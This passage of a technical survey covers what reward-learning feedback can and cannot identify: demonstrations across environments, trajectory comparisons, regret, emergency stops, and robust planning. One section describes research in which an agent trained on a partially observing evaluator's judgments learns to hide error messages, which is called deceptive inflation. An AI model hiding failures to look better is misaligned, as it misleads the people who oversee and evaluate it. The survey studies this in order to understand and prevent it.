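The condition fails if the actions have too little influence over where the agent goes. In the extreme case, where no action affects the next state in either environment, the SA equations reduce to S distinct ones, and S dimensions remain free. By contrast, Cao and colleagues show that changing the discount rate is always enough for a one-dimensional linear system with a quadratic reward. In the two-step example, the two environments together determine four of the six dimensions, one fewer than the general maximum, because a bonus for every first step and a bonus for every second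 step can be added independently without changing the optimal policy. No change to the slip probabilities would determine a fifth dimension.

A pair of environments can satisfy the rank condition and be nearly useless. If b slips only 1% of the time, the expert chooses a 75.4% of the time under r and 74.6% under r′. It takes about 13,000 demonstrations for this gap to equal two standard errors. Cao and colleagues measure this weakness by the ratio of the largest singular value of the system of equations to the second smallest. They use the second smallest because the constant shift makes the smallest zero.

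They tested the theory on a random process with 10 states and 5 actions, again giving the learner the exact policies. With only the policy for a discount of 0.95, six runs from different starting points fitted the policy almost perfectly but failed to recover the true reward. When they added the policy for a discount of 0.25, the runs consistently recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

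The expert must also know about the change. An expert who had not noticed that action b slips would still choose action a 75% of the time, and the learner would wrongly conclude that L and R have equal value.

Amin and Singh studied a related problem in 2016, without entropy regularisation and with rewards that depend only on the state. A learner could identify such a reward up to a shift and a positive scale by observing the expert in several suitably chosen environments. Noiseless comparisons also leave the scale undetermined. Rolland, Viano and colleagues studied several experts with entropy regularisation in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in inverse reinforcement learning* (2022).

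### Angles between irrelevant subspaces

The rank condition either holds or fails, so it doesn't measure how far a reward learned in one environment can mislead an agent in another. *Towards the transferability of rewards recovered via regularized inverse reinforcement learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives sufficient conditions for transfer, measuring the similarity of two environments by the principal angles between their unidentified subspaces. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) explains this measure and uses it to build its tests.

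The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each further angle comes from repeating the search among vectors perpendicular to those already found. In the two-step example, two of the three angles are zero because the subspaces share the two step bonuses. The third is 15.8°, the angle between (1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1), which is irrelevant under the original dynamics, and (½, −½, −1, −1, 1, 1), which is irrelevant after the slip.

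The largest principal angle, θ, can be used to bound lost return. Suppose a learned reward has an error of length ℓ that is irrelevant in the old environment. The part of this error that is relevant in the new environment has length at most ℓ sin θ. Multiplying ℓ sin θ by the length of the difference between two policies' visit counts gives a bound on the error in the predicted gap between their returns.

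Subtracting the shared bonuses from r′ − r leaves a vector of length 4.9, and its relevant part after the slip has length 4.9 × sin 15.8° = 1.33. The visit counts for taking a and for taking b, each followed by the best second action, differ by a vector of length 1.58, so the predicted gap can be wrong by at most 1.33 × 1.58 = 2.1. The actual error is 2, because a is ahead by 1.5 under r and b is ahead by 0.5 under r′.

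With a 1% slip, the largest angle is only 0.27°, and the reward r′ causes no harm because a is still ahead, 5 to 4.03. To reverse the choice, the learned reward would have to differ from r by more than 101 times (1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0), compared with 3 times when b slips half the time. A small angle therefore protects an agent only if something limits the size of the error. Comparisons and demonstrations in the old environment cannot limit it, so the limit has to come from an assumption about the reward or from a rule that keeps the learned vector short.

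These angles also show why two nearly identical environments are a poor pair for learning a reward. A reward learned in one can be safely reused in the other, but watching an expert in the second adds almost no information about the reward directions that the first left undetermined.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environments. Their examples are a robotics laboratory that can cheaply change the friction or mass of an object, and a driving simulator that can change the road conditions. In both, getting a skilled person to demonstrate the task is the expensive part.

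The learner has a fixed list of environments with known dynamics. They share one unknown reward, which is linear in known features. In each round, the learner picks an environment and sees the expert act there. It aims to find a reward that works well in every environment on the list, so the measure is the largest loss in entropy-regularised return across them.

The information from each environment is the Hessian of the optimal value, which is zero along unidentified directions. The learner adds up the Hessians from the environments it has used. It then looks for an environment whose Hessian is large in directions where the total is still small, and asks the expert to act in that environment.

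Because the Hessian depends on the unknown reward, the learner needs a rough estimate before it can choose well. The algorithm therefore begins with a warm-up phase, in which it uses each environment in turn. After the warm-up, Villin and colleagues prove that the worst loss falls roughly in proportion to

d⋆d / (number of demonstrations),

where d is the dimension of the span of all the environments' relevant subspaces and d⋆ is a related measure that also reflects noise. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. For a learner that keeps using them in turn, the corresponding guarantee contains the number of environments instead of d. This favours active choice when the list is longer than d.

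For an environment outside the list, the bound has a second term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. It depends on how much the new environment relies on directions that are irrelevant in every listed environment, multiplied by the square of a known limit on the size of the reward parameters. In the two-step example, a list containing the original dynamics and the slip leaves only the two step bonuses undetermined. The second term is then zero for any other slip probability, so the learner can predict the best action in those environments without having seen them.

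The first experiments used random processes with 20 states and 5 actions, lists of ten environments, and 100 demonstrations. In the "uniform" lists, a reward learned in one environment transferred about equally badly to all the others. In the "arbitrary" lists, some pairs of environments were much more alike than others. The table shows the largest loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

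| Method | Uniform lists | Arbitrary lists |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method (2024) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Most of the improvement on the uniform lists came from using more than one environment. Choosing which environments to use mattered much more on the arbitrary lists, where the algorithm concentrated on environments that were either representative of the others or very different from them. When all ten environments were equivalent, the choice made no difference.

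The last two rows show that a reward learned in a single environment did worse than a direct copy of the expert's behaviour on both kinds of list. This counts against the common claim that a reward is inherently easier to transfer than a policy. The learner had filled in the unidentified part of the reward without evidence, and that part mattered in the new environments.

In a second experiment, an agent moved through mazes with 49 cells and three goals. The 100 mazes on the list had the same goal rewards but different walls. Without a warm-up, active choice performed as well after 20 demonstrations as using the mazes in turn did after 100. Active choice often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. The expert wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward.

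The version that usually did best skips the warm-up that the theorems require. Villin and colleagues can't compute the required length in practice, so they set the warm-up to a third of the budget, and they consider even this too cautious. The experts were also simulated and followed the assumed model exactly. If an expert departs from the model, the guarantees include an extra error proportional to how far the expert's behaviour is from optimal.

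### Assumptions about the form of the reward

A learner that cannot observe a second environment may still rule out some rewards by assuming that the true reward has a simple form. This helps if adding an irrelevant vector to the reward would usually break that form. If the assumption is linear, the irrelevant vectors that satisfy it remain undetermined.

Cao and colleagues show that when the reward depends only on the state, the expert's policy determines it up to a constant if and only if every function of the state with the same expected next value under all actions is constant. With deterministic transitions, this can be checked on a graph that links two states whenever the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state by choosing different actions. The policy determines the reward up to a constant exactly when these links connect all the states. The same test works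 for random transitions if the number of actions with linearly independent next-state distributions in each state equals the number of possible next states.

In the two-step example, L and R are linked because both are one step from s0, but s0 is not linked to either. A state-only assumption therefore determines how L compares with R but leaves the two step bonuses free, which is as much as the slip achieves. However, the assumption is false for r. In L, the expert chooses d over c 88% of the time even though both actions end the episode, and no state-only reward can explain that. The learner can detect the mistake here because the equations for the state values have no solution.

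A deadline can also help identify a reward that is the same at every step. Near the end of an episode, the expert's choices depend mostly on immediate rewards, while earlier choices also reflect the future, so comparing early and late behaviour helps to separate the two. Cao and colleagues extend a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues to random transitions and give a second rank condition. This condition uses a matrix with one row for each sequence of T actions, listing the discounted expected number of visits to each state. If the agent can be in any state at the last step and the learner knows the final reward, the time-dependent policy determines the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank of the matrix equals the number of states.

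The earlier process with states X and Y satisfies this condition. With two steps starting from X, the agent acts either twice in X or once in each state, which gives the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). These have rank 2, which agrees with the finding that a constant shift is the process's only irrelevant direction. The two-step example does not satisfy the condition because the agent never returns to s0, so the expert never acts in the same state at two different times.

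If the reward can change between steps, there are many more ways to explain the same behaviour. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for an explanation with the fewest reward changes. Their algorithm starts at the end of the episode and finds the longest final stretch that a single fixed reward can explain. It then repeats the search backwards from the start of that stretch. They prove that this finds the smallest number of changes in polynomial time, although minimising changes of this kind is hard in general.

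They also assume that a few unknown features generate the rewards at all steps. To find the fewest such features, they minimise the rank of a matrix under linear constraints, using convex approximations.

However, the simplest explanation may be neither unique nor true. In the two-step example, a single fixed reward function can represent either r or r′, so both have zero changes. A preference for fewer changes gives no reason to choose between them, and the slip would still expose the difference.

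### How much of the reward to learn

Economists have long wanted to recover preferences themselves because they need to predict behaviour under untried policies. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark's very high tax on new cars. The tax had changed too little for anyone to predict the effects of a cut from historical data. A 2022 study by Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated car owners' preferences and simulated their choices under other taxes. It found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher fuel tax could raise revenue, reduce emissions and leave most people better off.

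Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, make a similar case for learning from comparisons. They want a reward that is accurate for every state-action pair, which they argue makes it safer and easier to transfer and interpret. They say that learning only a good policy requires accuracy just in the part of the state-action space that the policy visits. They call a reward compatible if it predicts a person's preferences between all possible pairs of trajectories.

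That understates what a fixed task needs. The earlier reward that was wrong only at (R,d) was accurate everywhere the optimal policy goes, yet it led to the worst trajectory. To find the best policy, a learner must also know that the alternatives are no better. But the relevant part of the reward is enough to determine this, so it is not a reason to learn the irrelevant part.

Interpretability is also a weaker reason to learn more about the reward than it seems. Someone who read r′ would conclude that action a is undesirable, although its true reward is 2. But in a fixed environment, the shaped version (0, −1, −2, 0, 0, −4) lists the loss from each suboptimal action and is arguably easier to read than r. Transfer is the strongest reason to learn more, because using r′ after the environment changes leads to a real loss.

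Drago and colleagues' formulation gives each step its own reward and allows a trajectory to be any sequence of state-action pairs, including impossible ones. The two-step example then has 12 reward numbers. A learner must determine only 10, because adding a constant to all the rewards at a step never matters. Ranking policies takes three numbers under the original dynamics and four under any slip probabilities. The other six of the 10 concern situations such as being in L at the first step or in s0 at the second.

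The number of comparisons depends on how people answer. With H steps and SA state-action pairs, Drago and colleagues give these figures.

| Feedback | Comparisons for a reward accurate everywhere | Two-step example |
|---|---|---|
| Noiseless, all questions fixed in advance | at least H × SA(SA − 1)/2 | 30 |
| Noiseless, each question chosen after the last answer | at least of order H × SA log₂(SA) | 20 |
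| Exact preference probabilities | at least H(SA − 1) | 10 |

The figure of 20 comes from sorting the six pairs at each step, which takes ten comparisons per step in the worst case. Three noiseless comparisons are enough to find the best of the four trajectories that can occur.

Real answers are noisy, and the learner has to repeat each question. For the logistic link, Drago and colleagues describe an algorithm that needs at most on the order of

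S⁴A⁴H / (ε²V²)

comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming that the rewards are not too large. Here ε is the permitted reward error. V depends on the most lopsided question the learner has to ask, and equals p(1 − p) if people answer that question one way with probability p. Doubling the number of state-action pairs can therefore multiply the bound by 16. Drago and colleagues accept that their goal takes more comparisons than finding a good policy, but they do not calculate how many more.

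V is largest when the two answers to every question are about equally likely, so the best plan is to compare each reward with the next largest. At the second step of the two-step example, the rewards in order are 0, 1, 3 and 4. Comparing neighbours gives differences of 1, 2 and 1, and V is 0.105. If the plan also compared 0 with 4, V would fall to 0.018 and the bound would be about 35 times larger.

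Drago and colleagues prove that, when answers are noiseless, leaving out even one necessary question can produce the largest possible reward error in some environment. This worst-case result concerns reward values, and such an error may not change the best policy.

Even a complete set of noiseless answers doesn't guarantee that a learned reward will transfer to a new environment. Suppose three one-step trajectories have returns of 0, 1 and 3 under one reward and 0, 2 and 3 under another. The ranking is the same under both, so the answers fit either reward. But an action that leads to the best or worst trajectory with equal probability has an expected return of 1.5, which beats the middle trajectory only under the first reward. For the reward to transfer to an environment with random transitions, the learner also needs to know the sizes of the differences between returns, which noisy answers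 can reveal if the learner knows the link function.

Drago and colleagues' method gets its extra information from questions about impossible trajectories. In the two-step example, the learner could ask someone to compare taking a and then d in L with taking a and then c in R, although a never leads to R. Under the logistic link, people would prefer the version with L 27% of the time if the reward is r and 95% if r′. One such question can replace watching an expert after the slip. However, people would have to judge episodes that never happen, and Drago and colleagues list the need to be able to construct any trajectory as a limitation of their method.

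Their simulations do not test transfer either, because they used the same environment for learning and evaluation. In random processes with three states and three actions, policies computed from the learned rewards had average returns between 3.572 and 3.576, against an optimum of 3.576. Without a change of environment, any reward with the correct relevant part would have done equally well.

If a designer can list the possible changes to the environment, the learner needs to learn only the reward directions that matter in at least one of the resulting environments. In the two-step example with an uncertain slip, the learner must learn one more number than the fixed task requires, and six fewer than it would need to learn a reward that is accurate everywhere.

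## What comparisons of trajectories can identify, from 2022

In a fixed environment, comparisons of possible trajectories can identify every part of the reward that affects which policy is best. This holds if people compare all the trajectories the agent could produce, their answers depend only on the difference in return, and the learner knows the link function, which must be strictly increasing.

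To see why, suppose v is an unidentified direction, so that adding v to the reward changes no preference probability. Under a strictly increasing link, equal probabilities mean equal differences in return. Therefore

v · (x(τ₂) − x(τ₁)) = 0

for every pair of feasible trajectories. Now take any two policies and draw one trajectory from each, independently. On average, the visit counts of the two trajectories differ by exactly the difference between the policies' expected visit counts:

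x(π₂) − x(π₁) = Σ P(τ₁ | π₁) P(τ₂ | π₂) (x(τ₂) − x(τ₁)).

Since v is orthogonal to every term in the sum, it is orthogonal to the left side too, so v is an irrelevant dimension. The reverse does not hold, because comparisons can identify some irrelevant dimensions, as they did when the starting state was random.

People can skip some pairs as long as a chain of comparisons connects each trajectory to every other. In the two-step example, comparing a-d with each of the other three is enough.

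### Fragments, whole trajectories and lotteries

Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to the reward leave each kind of comparison unaffected. They assume unlimited data and a decision process that runs forever with a known discount. The reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state. A fragment is any finite sequence of possible transitions, including the empty one, and can start in any state. Noisy comparisons follow the logistic link with a known temperature, while noiseless ones show only which return is higher. A lottery is a probability distribution over whole trajectories, and people always choose the lottery with the higher expected return.

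| Comparisons | Undetected changes to the reward |
|---|---|
| Noisy, fragments | Any change to impossible transitions |
| Noisy, whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state; any change to unreachable transitions |
| Lotteries | The same as for noisy whole trajectories, plus positive scaling |
| Noiseless, whole trajectories | At least the same as for lotteries |
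| Noiseless, fragments | At least positive scaling and any change to impossible transitions; at most zero-preserving monotonic transformations and any change to impossible transitions |

The first three rows are exact and the last two give bounds.

The condition on starting states is needed because people can compare trajectories that start in different states. Their answers then reveal a difference in potential that no policy can use, as in the earlier example with a random start.

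Comparing fragments reveals more than comparing whole trajectories. The empty fragment has a return of zero, so comparing a single step with it reveals that step's reward. In the two-step example, people would prefer taking a to doing nothing 88% of the time under r = (2, 0, 1, 3, 4, 0) and 12% of the time under r′ = (−2, 0, 5, 7, 4, 0). Comparisons of whole trajectories cannot distinguish these two rewards. But people have to judge the step by its own reward and ignore the fact that it leads to L. The fragments must also differ in length. If they all have the same length, as in the video clips used by Christiano and colleagues, the comparisons cannot detect a constant added to every reward.

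Even when choices are noiseless, comparisons between lotteries can show how far apart returns are. Suppose people choose between b-c for certain and a gamble that gives a-d with probability p and b-d otherwise. The gamble has an expected return of 5p, which equals the return of b-c at p = 0.8, so people are indifferent there. If a-c replaces b-c, they are indifferent at p = 0.6. The learner then knows the return of every trajectory on a scale where b-d is 0 and a-d is 1, which is enough to rank all policies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used the same idea to derive utilities from choices between gambles.

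Noiseless comparisons of fragments give only their order, and how much of the reward they leave undetermined depends on the process. A zero-preserving monotonic transformation preserves the order of the individual rewards and keeps the same rewards at zero. Raising the reward for (R,c) from 4 to 4.5 is such a transformation, and it leaves the order of all fragments in the two-step example unchanged. Raising it to 6 is another, but this makes b-c better than a-d, so comparing those two trajectories reveals the change.

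### Ranking data by what it leaves open

Skalse and colleagues rank data sources by ambiguity, using the same test they use for harmless ambiguity. Source f is no more ambiguous than source g if any two rewards that produce the same data from f also produce the same data from g. If the data from one source can be computed from the data from another, the first source is at least as ambiguous as the second. For example, the preference probabilities for fragments determine those for whole trajectories. These determine the choices between lotteries, which determine the noiseless order of whole trajectories.

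The same ranking also includes the uses of a reward. Almost any of these sources is enough to compute the trajectories that an optimal policy produces, and so to plan in the same environment. Noiseless comparisons are an exception when transitions are random.

Some sources are incomparable because each detects changes that the other misses. The return of an episode reveals S′-redistribution, which keeps the expected reward of each state-action pair fixed, but not potential shaping that is zero at the starting states. Q-values, which give the expected return of taking an action and then following a policy, reveal this shaping but not S′-redistribution. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two incomparable sources always leaves less ambiguity than either alone.

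This ranking holds only within one environment. If S′-redistribution cannot be detected from the data, a reward that fits perfectly may assign any expected value to a state-action pair whose dynamics later change. Comparisons of fragments have a weaker form of this problem. In the two-step example, action b never leads to L, so no comparison of possible fragments constrains the reward for that transition. If b later starts leading to L some of the time, its expected reward could be anything. The problem disappears if the designer assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action, as in the six-number vector.

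### When segment comparisons do not fix the policy

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines whether comparisons of short trajectory segments determine the set of optimal policies. It assumes unlimited answers about every pair of segments of some fixed length. It calls a preference model identifiable if every reward and discount that fits these answers perfectly has the same optimal policies as the true reward and discount. The paper proves that the usual model, which bases preferences on partial return (the sum of the rewards within a segment), is not identifiable in general.

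One counterexample combines noiseless answers with random transitions. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that wins or loses with equal probability, where a loss is worth −10. If a win is worth 11, the risky action has an expected return of 0.5 and is optimal. If a win is worth 9, its expected return is −0.5 and the safe action is optimal. Noiseless answers reveal only the order of the three outcomes, which is the same in both cases, so they cannot determine which action is optimal, just as they could not guarantee transfer to an environment with random transitions.

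Logistic noise solves this in principle, but not always in practice. At a temperature of 1, people would choose the safe outcome over the win about once in 60,000 answers if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9, so it would take a huge number of answers to tell these rates apart. At a temperature of 10, they would choose the win 75% of the time if it is worth 11 and 71% of the time if it is worth 9, and these rates are much easier to distinguish.

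Short segments can cause the same failure without any randomness. Suppose people in the two-step example compare single steps without noise. Raising the reward for (R,c) from 4 to 6 leaves the order of the six rewards unchanged but changes the best trajectory from a-d to b-c. Knox and colleagues describe how to build similar examples for segments of any fixed length.

When episodes vary in length, adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal policy, but even noisy comparisons of equally long segments cannot reveal the change. For example, if the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal, adding 2 to every reward makes it avoid the goal. Noisy comparisons of fragments of different lengths, which Skalse and colleagues allow, would reveal the added constant.

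Comparisons of one-step segments also can't identify the discount γ. If the true reward is r′, a-d has a return of −2 + 7γ and b-c has a return of 4γ, so a-d is better only if γ is above two thirds. A learner that knows all six rewards exactly could therefore still choose the wrong first action if it doesn't know γ.

### Preferences based on regret

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret rather than by its partial return. The regret of an action is the value of the current state under optimal behaviour, minus the expected return of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards. A segment's regret is the sum of the regrets of its actions. They compare a car speeding towards a brick wall with a car that escapes a crash but scrapes the wall. The first has the higher partial return because it has not hit anything yet, but most people would probably prefer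 the second.

The proof that regret identifies the optimal policies assumes little about people's answers. People must choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time, and choose evenly when the regrets are equal. A segment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, and the agent can begin such a segment in any state. Together, the highest-ranked segments therefore contain every optimal action and no others. Any reward that fits the answers ranks the segments the same way, so it has the same optimal actions in every state.

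When people judge the gamble by regret, their answers do show which action is optimal. If a win is worth 11, they prefer even the loss of 10 to the safe outcome, because taking the risk was the right decision. If a win is worth 9, they prefer the safe outcome to both risky ones.

This is a lot to expect of a person, who must already know which actions are optimal and must disregard luck. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people with little expertise are less likely to know the optimal actions. They tested the model on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who compared segments of a delivery task on a grid. Regret predicted the answers better than partial return did, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that better matched the intended objective. But the task was deterministic, so the results do not show whether people ignore luck.

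Regret also reveals less about the reward than partial return can. In the two-step example, the regrets of the six actions are (0, 1, 2, 0, 0, 4), which is the shaped reward (0, −1, −2, 0, 0, −4) with its sign reversed. The regrets are the same under r and r′, so comparisons based on regret cannot distinguish the two rewards, whatever the length of the segments. Knowing the regrets is enough to plan in the original environment, but not after b begins to slip.

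A learner that wrongly assumes people compare by partial return may still choose well. If people actually compare single steps by regret, with logistic noise, the learner recovers (0, −1, −2, 0, 0, −4) plus an unknown constant and treats the result as the reward. The constant is harmless in this example, and the learner correctly chooses a-d.

### Evaluators who see only part of a trajectory

A person may also judge a trajectory without seeing all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the person sees an observation, forms a belief about what happened, and compares expected returns under that belief.

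Let X be the matrix whose rows are the visit counts of the feasible trajectories, so that Xr lists their returns. Let B have one row for each observation, giving the probability that the evaluator assigns to each trajectory. The expected returns, as the evaluator sees them, are then BXr. Each row of B sums to 1, so a constant added to every return passes through unchanged. Even if the learner knows B exactly, unlimited comparisons determine the returns only up to a constant and any vector in

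ker B ∩ im X.

Here im X contains every list of returns that some reward can produce, and ker B contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under each of the evaluator's beliefs. If the evaluator sees everything, B is the identity matrix and ker B contains only zero. Lang and colleagues attach rewards to states alone, but the algebra is the same. They contrast this ambiguity, which can change the optimal policy, with the harmless ambiguity of potential shaping.

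Suppose the evaluator in the two-step example cannot see what the agent does in L and believes that c and d are equally likely there. The evaluator then values going left at 4, b-c at 4 and b-d at 0. The vector (0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0) raises the return of a-d by 1 and lowers that of a-c by 1, so the average stays at 4. The learner knows that the four returns are

(4 − t, 4 + t, 4, 0)

for some t, up to a constant, but no number of answers will reveal that t = 1. This direction is relevant, because it determines whether the agent should choose c or d.

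Hidden information does not always create ambiguity. Suppose an agent acts twice in the same state, and each time c gives a reward of u and d gives a reward of w. The evaluator can't see the second action if the first was c, and again considers both possibilities equally likely. The kernel of B contains the change that raises the return of c-c by 1 and lowers that of c-d by 1, but no reward can produce this change, because c-d and d-c always have the same return and the evaluator can see d-c. Comparing d-c with d-d reveals u − w, which determines every difference in return between trajectories.

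Lang and colleagues illustrate each case with a software agent that installs packages and an evaluator who reads the log. In the first example, the agent can hide error messages. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent hid errors, so the evaluator's answers determine only an average reward for the two kinds of success. A reward function can therefore fit the answers while assigning an arbitrarily high value to success with hidden errors. In the second example, the agent can produce a long log that the evaluator dislikes, and the answers determine the returns.

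The usual training method ignores the problem and optimises how good trajectories look to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues study the case where a given trajectory always produces the same observation. They compare a truly optimal policy that does not look best with a best-looking policy that is not truly optimal. Relative to the optimal policy, the best-looking policy must make the evaluator overestimate its returns more (deceptive inflation), underestimate them less while earning a lower true return (overjustification), or both.

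Lang and colleagues tested modelling the evaluator's beliefs as a remedy in four settings of the software examples, using a simulated evaluator. The usual method never found the optimal policy. The method that used B, the model of those beliefs, found it in three settings, although they attribute one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in B causes at most a proportional error in the inferred returns. When ambiguity remains, even a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs does not remove it.

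People rarely assign probabilities to whole trajectories. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes a belief as a list of features and how strongly the person thinks each is present. The return is a weighted sum of the features. The ambiguity vanishes, for example, if every set of feature values that can occur is a linear combination of the sets the person believes in after some observation.

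The evaluator's beliefs don't have to be correct, because the learner can correct for errors it knows about. An evaluator who always mistakes c for d in L, and d for c, would value a-c at 5 and a-d at 3, and the learner could swap the two values back. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to construct approximate belief models, but their work is theoretical and does not test this.

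### Corrections and emergency stops

People can also correct an agent's trajectory or stop it partway through. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compare these two kinds of feedback with demonstrations and ordinary comparisons. Their teacher makes no mistakes, so each piece of feedback gives one or more linear inequalities that the reward must satisfy. They measure ambiguity by the volume of the set of reward vectors of length at most one that satisfy all the inequalities.

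Unlimited comparisons provably leave a smaller volume of rewards consistent with the feedback than any other kind of unlimited feedback does. A comparison can involve any two trajectories, while a demonstration shows only that an optimal trajectory is at least as good as others from the same start. A correction relates two trajectories with the same start, much as comparisons of a language model's answers usually involve two answers to the same prompt. An emergency stop relates a trajectory to a halted version of itself.

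The proof assumes that comparisons provide at least one ordering that the other feedback does not imply. For corrections, this requires at least two starting states. The two-step example has only one, so corrections there are just as informative as comparisons.

A smaller volume does not necessarily lead to a better policy. Demonstrating a-d shows that it is at least as good as the other three trajectories. Comparisons also rank those three, with b-c above a-c and a-c above b-d. This ranking reduces the volume, but it doesn't help an agent that only has to find the best trajectory in this environment.

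The result for emergency stops also requires halted trajectories to be among those that people can compare. Otherwise, a stop can distinguish rewards that comparisons cannot. Larian and colleagues represent a halted trajectory as one that repeats its last step until the end. In the two-step example, an agent halted after action a would collect the reward for (s0,a) twice, which gives 4 under r and −4 under r′. The teacher would therefore stop a-c, which has a return of 3, under r but not under r′, even though comparisons of the four complete trajectories cannot distinguish the two rewards.

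Emergency stops alone also never compare a trajectory through L with one through R. Subtracting 1 from the rewards for (s0,a), (L,c) and (L,d) changes both sides of every emergency-stop comparison by the same amount, so the teacher's decisions stay the same. But the return of a-d falls from 5 to 3, and b-c becomes the best trajectory. If the answers are noisy and follow a known logistic link, emergency stops and complete comparisons together determine all six rewards up to a constant. The two sources are incomparable here, and combining them reduces the ambiguity, as Skalse and colleagues proved.

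The order changed when Larian and colleagues allowed only five pieces of feedback of each kind. Demonstrations then left the smallest volume, because each one implies many inequalities. Comparisons caught up after 15 to 20 queries, while corrections and emergency stops levelled off sooner and left more ambiguity.

The teaching algorithm first chooses the environments that add the most new inequalities, then chooses feedback within them. In tests on ten unseen environments, averaged over ten runs, the learned rewards led to no regret in a grid world and almost none in a task with lava. Randomly chosen feedback did worse in both. In the lava task, random emergency stops were more useful than random comparisons because the stops tended to come just before the agent entered the lava, while most random pairs of trajectories did not differ in how much they touched it. All the feedback was simulated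 and free of errors.

### Planning for the worst remaining reward

A learner that cannot get more informative feedback still has to act. Most methods pick one reward that fits the data and treat it as the true one. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli instead keep the whole feasible set, which contains every reward consistent with the feedback. For each possible choice, they calculate the largest loss that any reward in this set would imply, and they pick the choice for which this loss is smallest:

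minimise over x the maximum over r in the feasible set of loss(r, x).

The loss depends on how the learner will use the reward. For planning, x is a policy, and the loss is how far its expected return falls short of the best possible. Irrelevant directions do not affect this loss in the original environment. The smallest achievable worst-case loss measures how uninformative the feedback is for the task.

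When the evaluator cannot see what happens in L, the returns are (4 − t, 4 + t, 4, 0) for some unknown t. Suppose the learner also knows that the rewards for c and d in L differ by at most 4, so t lies between −2 and 2. Choosing a-d could then earn 4 less than the best policy, because if t is −2, a-c has a return of 6 and a-d only 2. Going left and tossing a coin between c and d has an expected return of 4 and can lose at most 2. No policy has a smaller maximum loss. Under the true reward, the coin toss earns 1 less than a-d.

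The method can also be used to prepare for a change in the environment. Comparisons of whole trajectories cannot distinguish the rewards r + t(1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0), which include r′ at t = −4. Once b slips half the time, a is still worth 5 under all of these rewards, but b is worth 3.5 − t/2. If t lies between −4 and 4, always choosing b could lose up to 3.5, and always choosing a could lose up to 0.5. The robust policy chooses a seven eighths of the time and loses at most 0.44. Without a limit on t, the possible loss would be unbounded for any policy that ever chose a. Lazzati and Metelli limit t by assuming that every reward lies between 0 and 1.

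No single algorithm solves this problem efficiently for every kind of feedback and every use. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one given policy is than another. It accepts noiseless comparisons of trajectories or policies, as well as demonstrations within a known distance of optimal. It finds the smallest and largest differences in expected return, m and M, that any feasible reward allows. The best estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and its error is at most (M − m)/2. The algorithm computes both m and M by convex optimisation, gradually adjusting the reward and the penalties for violating the feedback.

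The policies and transition dynamics may be unknown, in which case the algorithm estimates them from samples. To come within ε of the best worst-case error, it needs at most on the order of

SAH⁵ / (ε²ξ²)

trajectories from each policy, ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The algorithm also has to explore the environments in which the demonstrations took place. The guarantee requires at least one reward that satisfies every piece of feedback with a margin of ξ. No such reward exists if the feedback implies an exact tie, for instance because the person ranks each of two trajectories at least as high as the other.

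In an example illustrating Rob-ReL, an agent drives along a three-lane road for five steps, and a person named Alice values the balls, squares and triangles on it at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. From one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories, the learner must estimate how much more Alice values always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39, but the feasible rewards allow any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returns the midpoint, 0.2, which has a worst-case error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary feasible reward could have led to an error of 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback does not establish which policy Alice prefers, and reporting only the estimate of 0.2 would hide this uncertainty.

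The simulations in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems* (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) also examine how the algorithm, Rob-ReL, behaves. Rob-ReL's guarantees depend on the true reward being in the feasible set. Because it treats every comparison as a strict constraint, one mistaken answer can exclude the true reward, and the reported worst-case error may then be too small.

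## Preferences over language-model answers and the offset for each prompt, from 2023

A language model receives a prompt x and returns an answer y. To train one on human preferences, developers usually show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They fit a reward model r(x,y) to these choices, then train the language model to give answers with high rewards. This is a one-step decision process in which the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action.

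People compare only answers to the same prompt, so adding a number c(x), the prompt offset, to every reward for prompt x doesn't change the reward differences between those answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that r(x,y) and r(x,y) + c(x) give the same Bradley-Terry probabilities for any function c. The comparisons therefore can't determine the offset, which can be different for each prompt. Rankings of several answers can't determine it either under the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model, because the offset cancels there too.

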